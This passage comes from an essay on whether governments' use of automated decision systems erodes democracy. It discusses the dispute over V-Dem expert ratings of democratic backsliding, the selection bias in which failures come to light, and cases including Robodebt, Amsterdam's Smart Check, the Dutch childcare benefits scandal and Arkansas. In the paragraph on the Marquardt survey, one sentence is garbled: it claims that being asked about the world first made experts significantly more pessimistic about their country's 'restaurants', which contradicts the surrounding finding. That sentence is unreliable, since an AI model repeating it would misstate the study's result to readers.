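There appears to be no cross-national study of whether governments' use of AI in decisions about people leads to later changes in democracy, and current data would make one difficult to do well. The number of systems a government reports depends heavily on its willingness to report them, and open governments are probably more willing, so a simple comparison could make AI look good for democracy. V-Dem also recalculates its democracy scores for all years with each new edition, so a researcher who compared the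 2020 score from an old report with the 2025 score from the latest one might mistake a revision for a real change.

### The dispute over expert ratings

Researchers also disagree about whether the scores measure democracy or experts' growing pessimism. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked for evidence of global decline in facts that require little judgement and found hardly any in the decade they examined. Ruling parties had lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s. Leaders who reached a term limit tried to evade it in 60 of 234 cases between 2000 and 2018, with no clear trend. The evidence on the press was mixed, since governments jailed more journalists but murders of journalists fell.

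Little and Meng offer two explanations for why the experts saw a decline that these facts don't show. Experts may have become stricter as news coverage of democratic backsliding grew, or leaders may have switched to subtler methods that election results and formal rules don't capture. They think the first probably accounts for at least some of the difference, but they can't rule out the second.

Knutsen, Marquardt and other V-Dem researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that the answer depends on what one means by democracy. They argue that elected leaders now mostly concentrate power by weakening courts, the press and civil society, which a measure centred on elections will largely miss. To limit bias, V-Dem has experts rate specific matters, such as election violence, on scales with defined levels, and uses a statistical model that gives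 less weight to experts who diverge from the others. The researchers concede a weakness that bears directly on the dispute, which is that the model probably couldn't correct the scores if all of a country's experts became stricter at the same time.

In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether pessimism about democracy worldwide affects how experts rate their own country. They surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade, and asked a random half about the world before asking about their own country. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), that half rated their country's trend at 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Being asked about the world first did make experts significantly more pessimistic about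 their country's restaurants.

This is moderately reassuring about the scores. However, Marquardt and colleagues are involved with V-Dem, only about a fifth of its experts took the survey, and the results are consistent with a modest effect. Answering one extra question is also very different from reading alarming news for ten years. The survey is better evidence that experts can judge their own country separately from the world than that their standards have stayed the same.

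In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng note that none of their critics disputed the finding about elections. If leaders really have weakened people's rights, they ask, why aren't those leaders staying in power longer? Voters may be punishing them, but nobody has established this.

Better data might not settle the dispute either. Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, tried to reproduce expert scores from observable facts. Little and Meng say that the result followed almost the same trend as their own index, but that Weitzel and colleagues read it as evidence of backsliding while acknowledging that the changes were tiny and within the margin of error. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how much evidence a claim of global decline needs. They also disagree about what makes a measure objective. The philosopher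 Sharon Crasnow distinguishes three aspects of objectivity in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* (2025).

Expert ratings of AI in government would have the same problems. Decay caused by opaque AI would be subtle and might never show up in election results, so stable elections don't rule it out. But an expert who has just read about Robodebt might judge every automated agency more harshly, so a low rating wouldn't prove decay. Measures such as the share of errors corrected depend less on an expert's mood, but somebody still has to decide whether refusing the claimant on the welding course was an error. Auditors could reduce bias by deciding each case without knowing whether software was involved, and by reporting how often they disagreed.

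A record of dated events could also help. Democratic Erosion (2025), in a guide to measuring decline, considers expert ratings and more objective data useful for comparing countries and years, but event data better for studying how erosion and resistance happen in practice. For automated decisions, the events would include approvals, warnings, court rulings and withdrawals. Such records are hard to combine into a national score, but they could show whether the tribunal lost influence before or after the software arrived.

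### The failures nobody exposed

Known failures are a misleading sample because failures of opaque systems are less likely to come to light. Suppose 100 systems with simple rules and 100 opaque systems fail equally badly. Outsiders can check a simple rule with a calculator, so they might expose 20 of the simple failures but only two of the opaque ones. Simple rules would then account for 20 of the 22 known failures. A researcher could easily conclude that opacity hardly matters, although half of all the failures involved opaque systems.

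This limits what we can conclude from the fact that the two largest known cases involved rules anyone could understand. Nobody knows how many opaque failures remain hidden, so we can't infer from the known cases whether such failures are common or rare.

Exposure also depends on the institutions being assessed. A country with independent courts, persistent journalists and a parliament that holds inquiries will uncover more scandals than one where nobody can investigate. Counting scandals could therefore make the healthier democracy look worse. The known cases also make correction look more reliable than it is, because an exposed system is more likely to end than an unnoticed one.

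To avoid these biases, researchers would have to choose systems before knowing how they turned out. They could draw 100 at random from government contracts and budgets and apply the six measures to all of them, including those that work without problems. Official registers would be a poor source because they can leave out most systems, as in the Netherlands. Contracts would miss software that agencies built themselves, so researchers would also need to ask agencies directly. Auditors with a legal right to documents could do this better than academics who depend on agencies' cooperation.

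### Applying the measures to the known cases

Amsterdam's Smart Check best fits ordinary change, because the city could measure how the model performed and withdraw the model. The Participation Council's objections didn't stop the pilot, but a democratic government can hear an objection and reject it.

Robodebt is harder to classify. The reasons for the debts could still be found, which counts against decay caused by opacity. Officials disregarded a tribunal, as political decay would also predict, but a court, the voters and a public inquiry could still act against the scheme. Robodebt is better described as unlawful administration that officials protected for too long than as a general breakdown of democratic control.

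In the Dutch scandal, the "all or nothing" rule looks like ordinary but extremely harsh policy, since judges knowingly upheld it. The nationality indicator fits decay caused by opacity better, because parents couldn't see it and the regulator lacked the records to check its early use. But the authority also gave the regulator a false answer, and missing records can result from bad management as well as complex software.

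In Arkansas, lawyers found the algorithm's errors once they had access, which suggests that the problem was outsourcing with inadequate checks rather than a system nobody could understand. The court order against it also took effect, although the department first tried to get around the order.

Nobody in any of the four cases recorded the most useful measure, which is the share of errors corrected before and after the software arrived. In Robodebt, the tribunal is known to have ruled against averaging 424 times, and more than 400,000 people received unlawful debts, so there was about one known ruling for every thousand people. The true share of debts corrected while the scheme was running must have been higher, because the department could also cancel debts itself. There is no comparable figure for the years before 2015, so we can't tell from Robodebt how much automation reduced people's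 chances of getting a mistake corrected.
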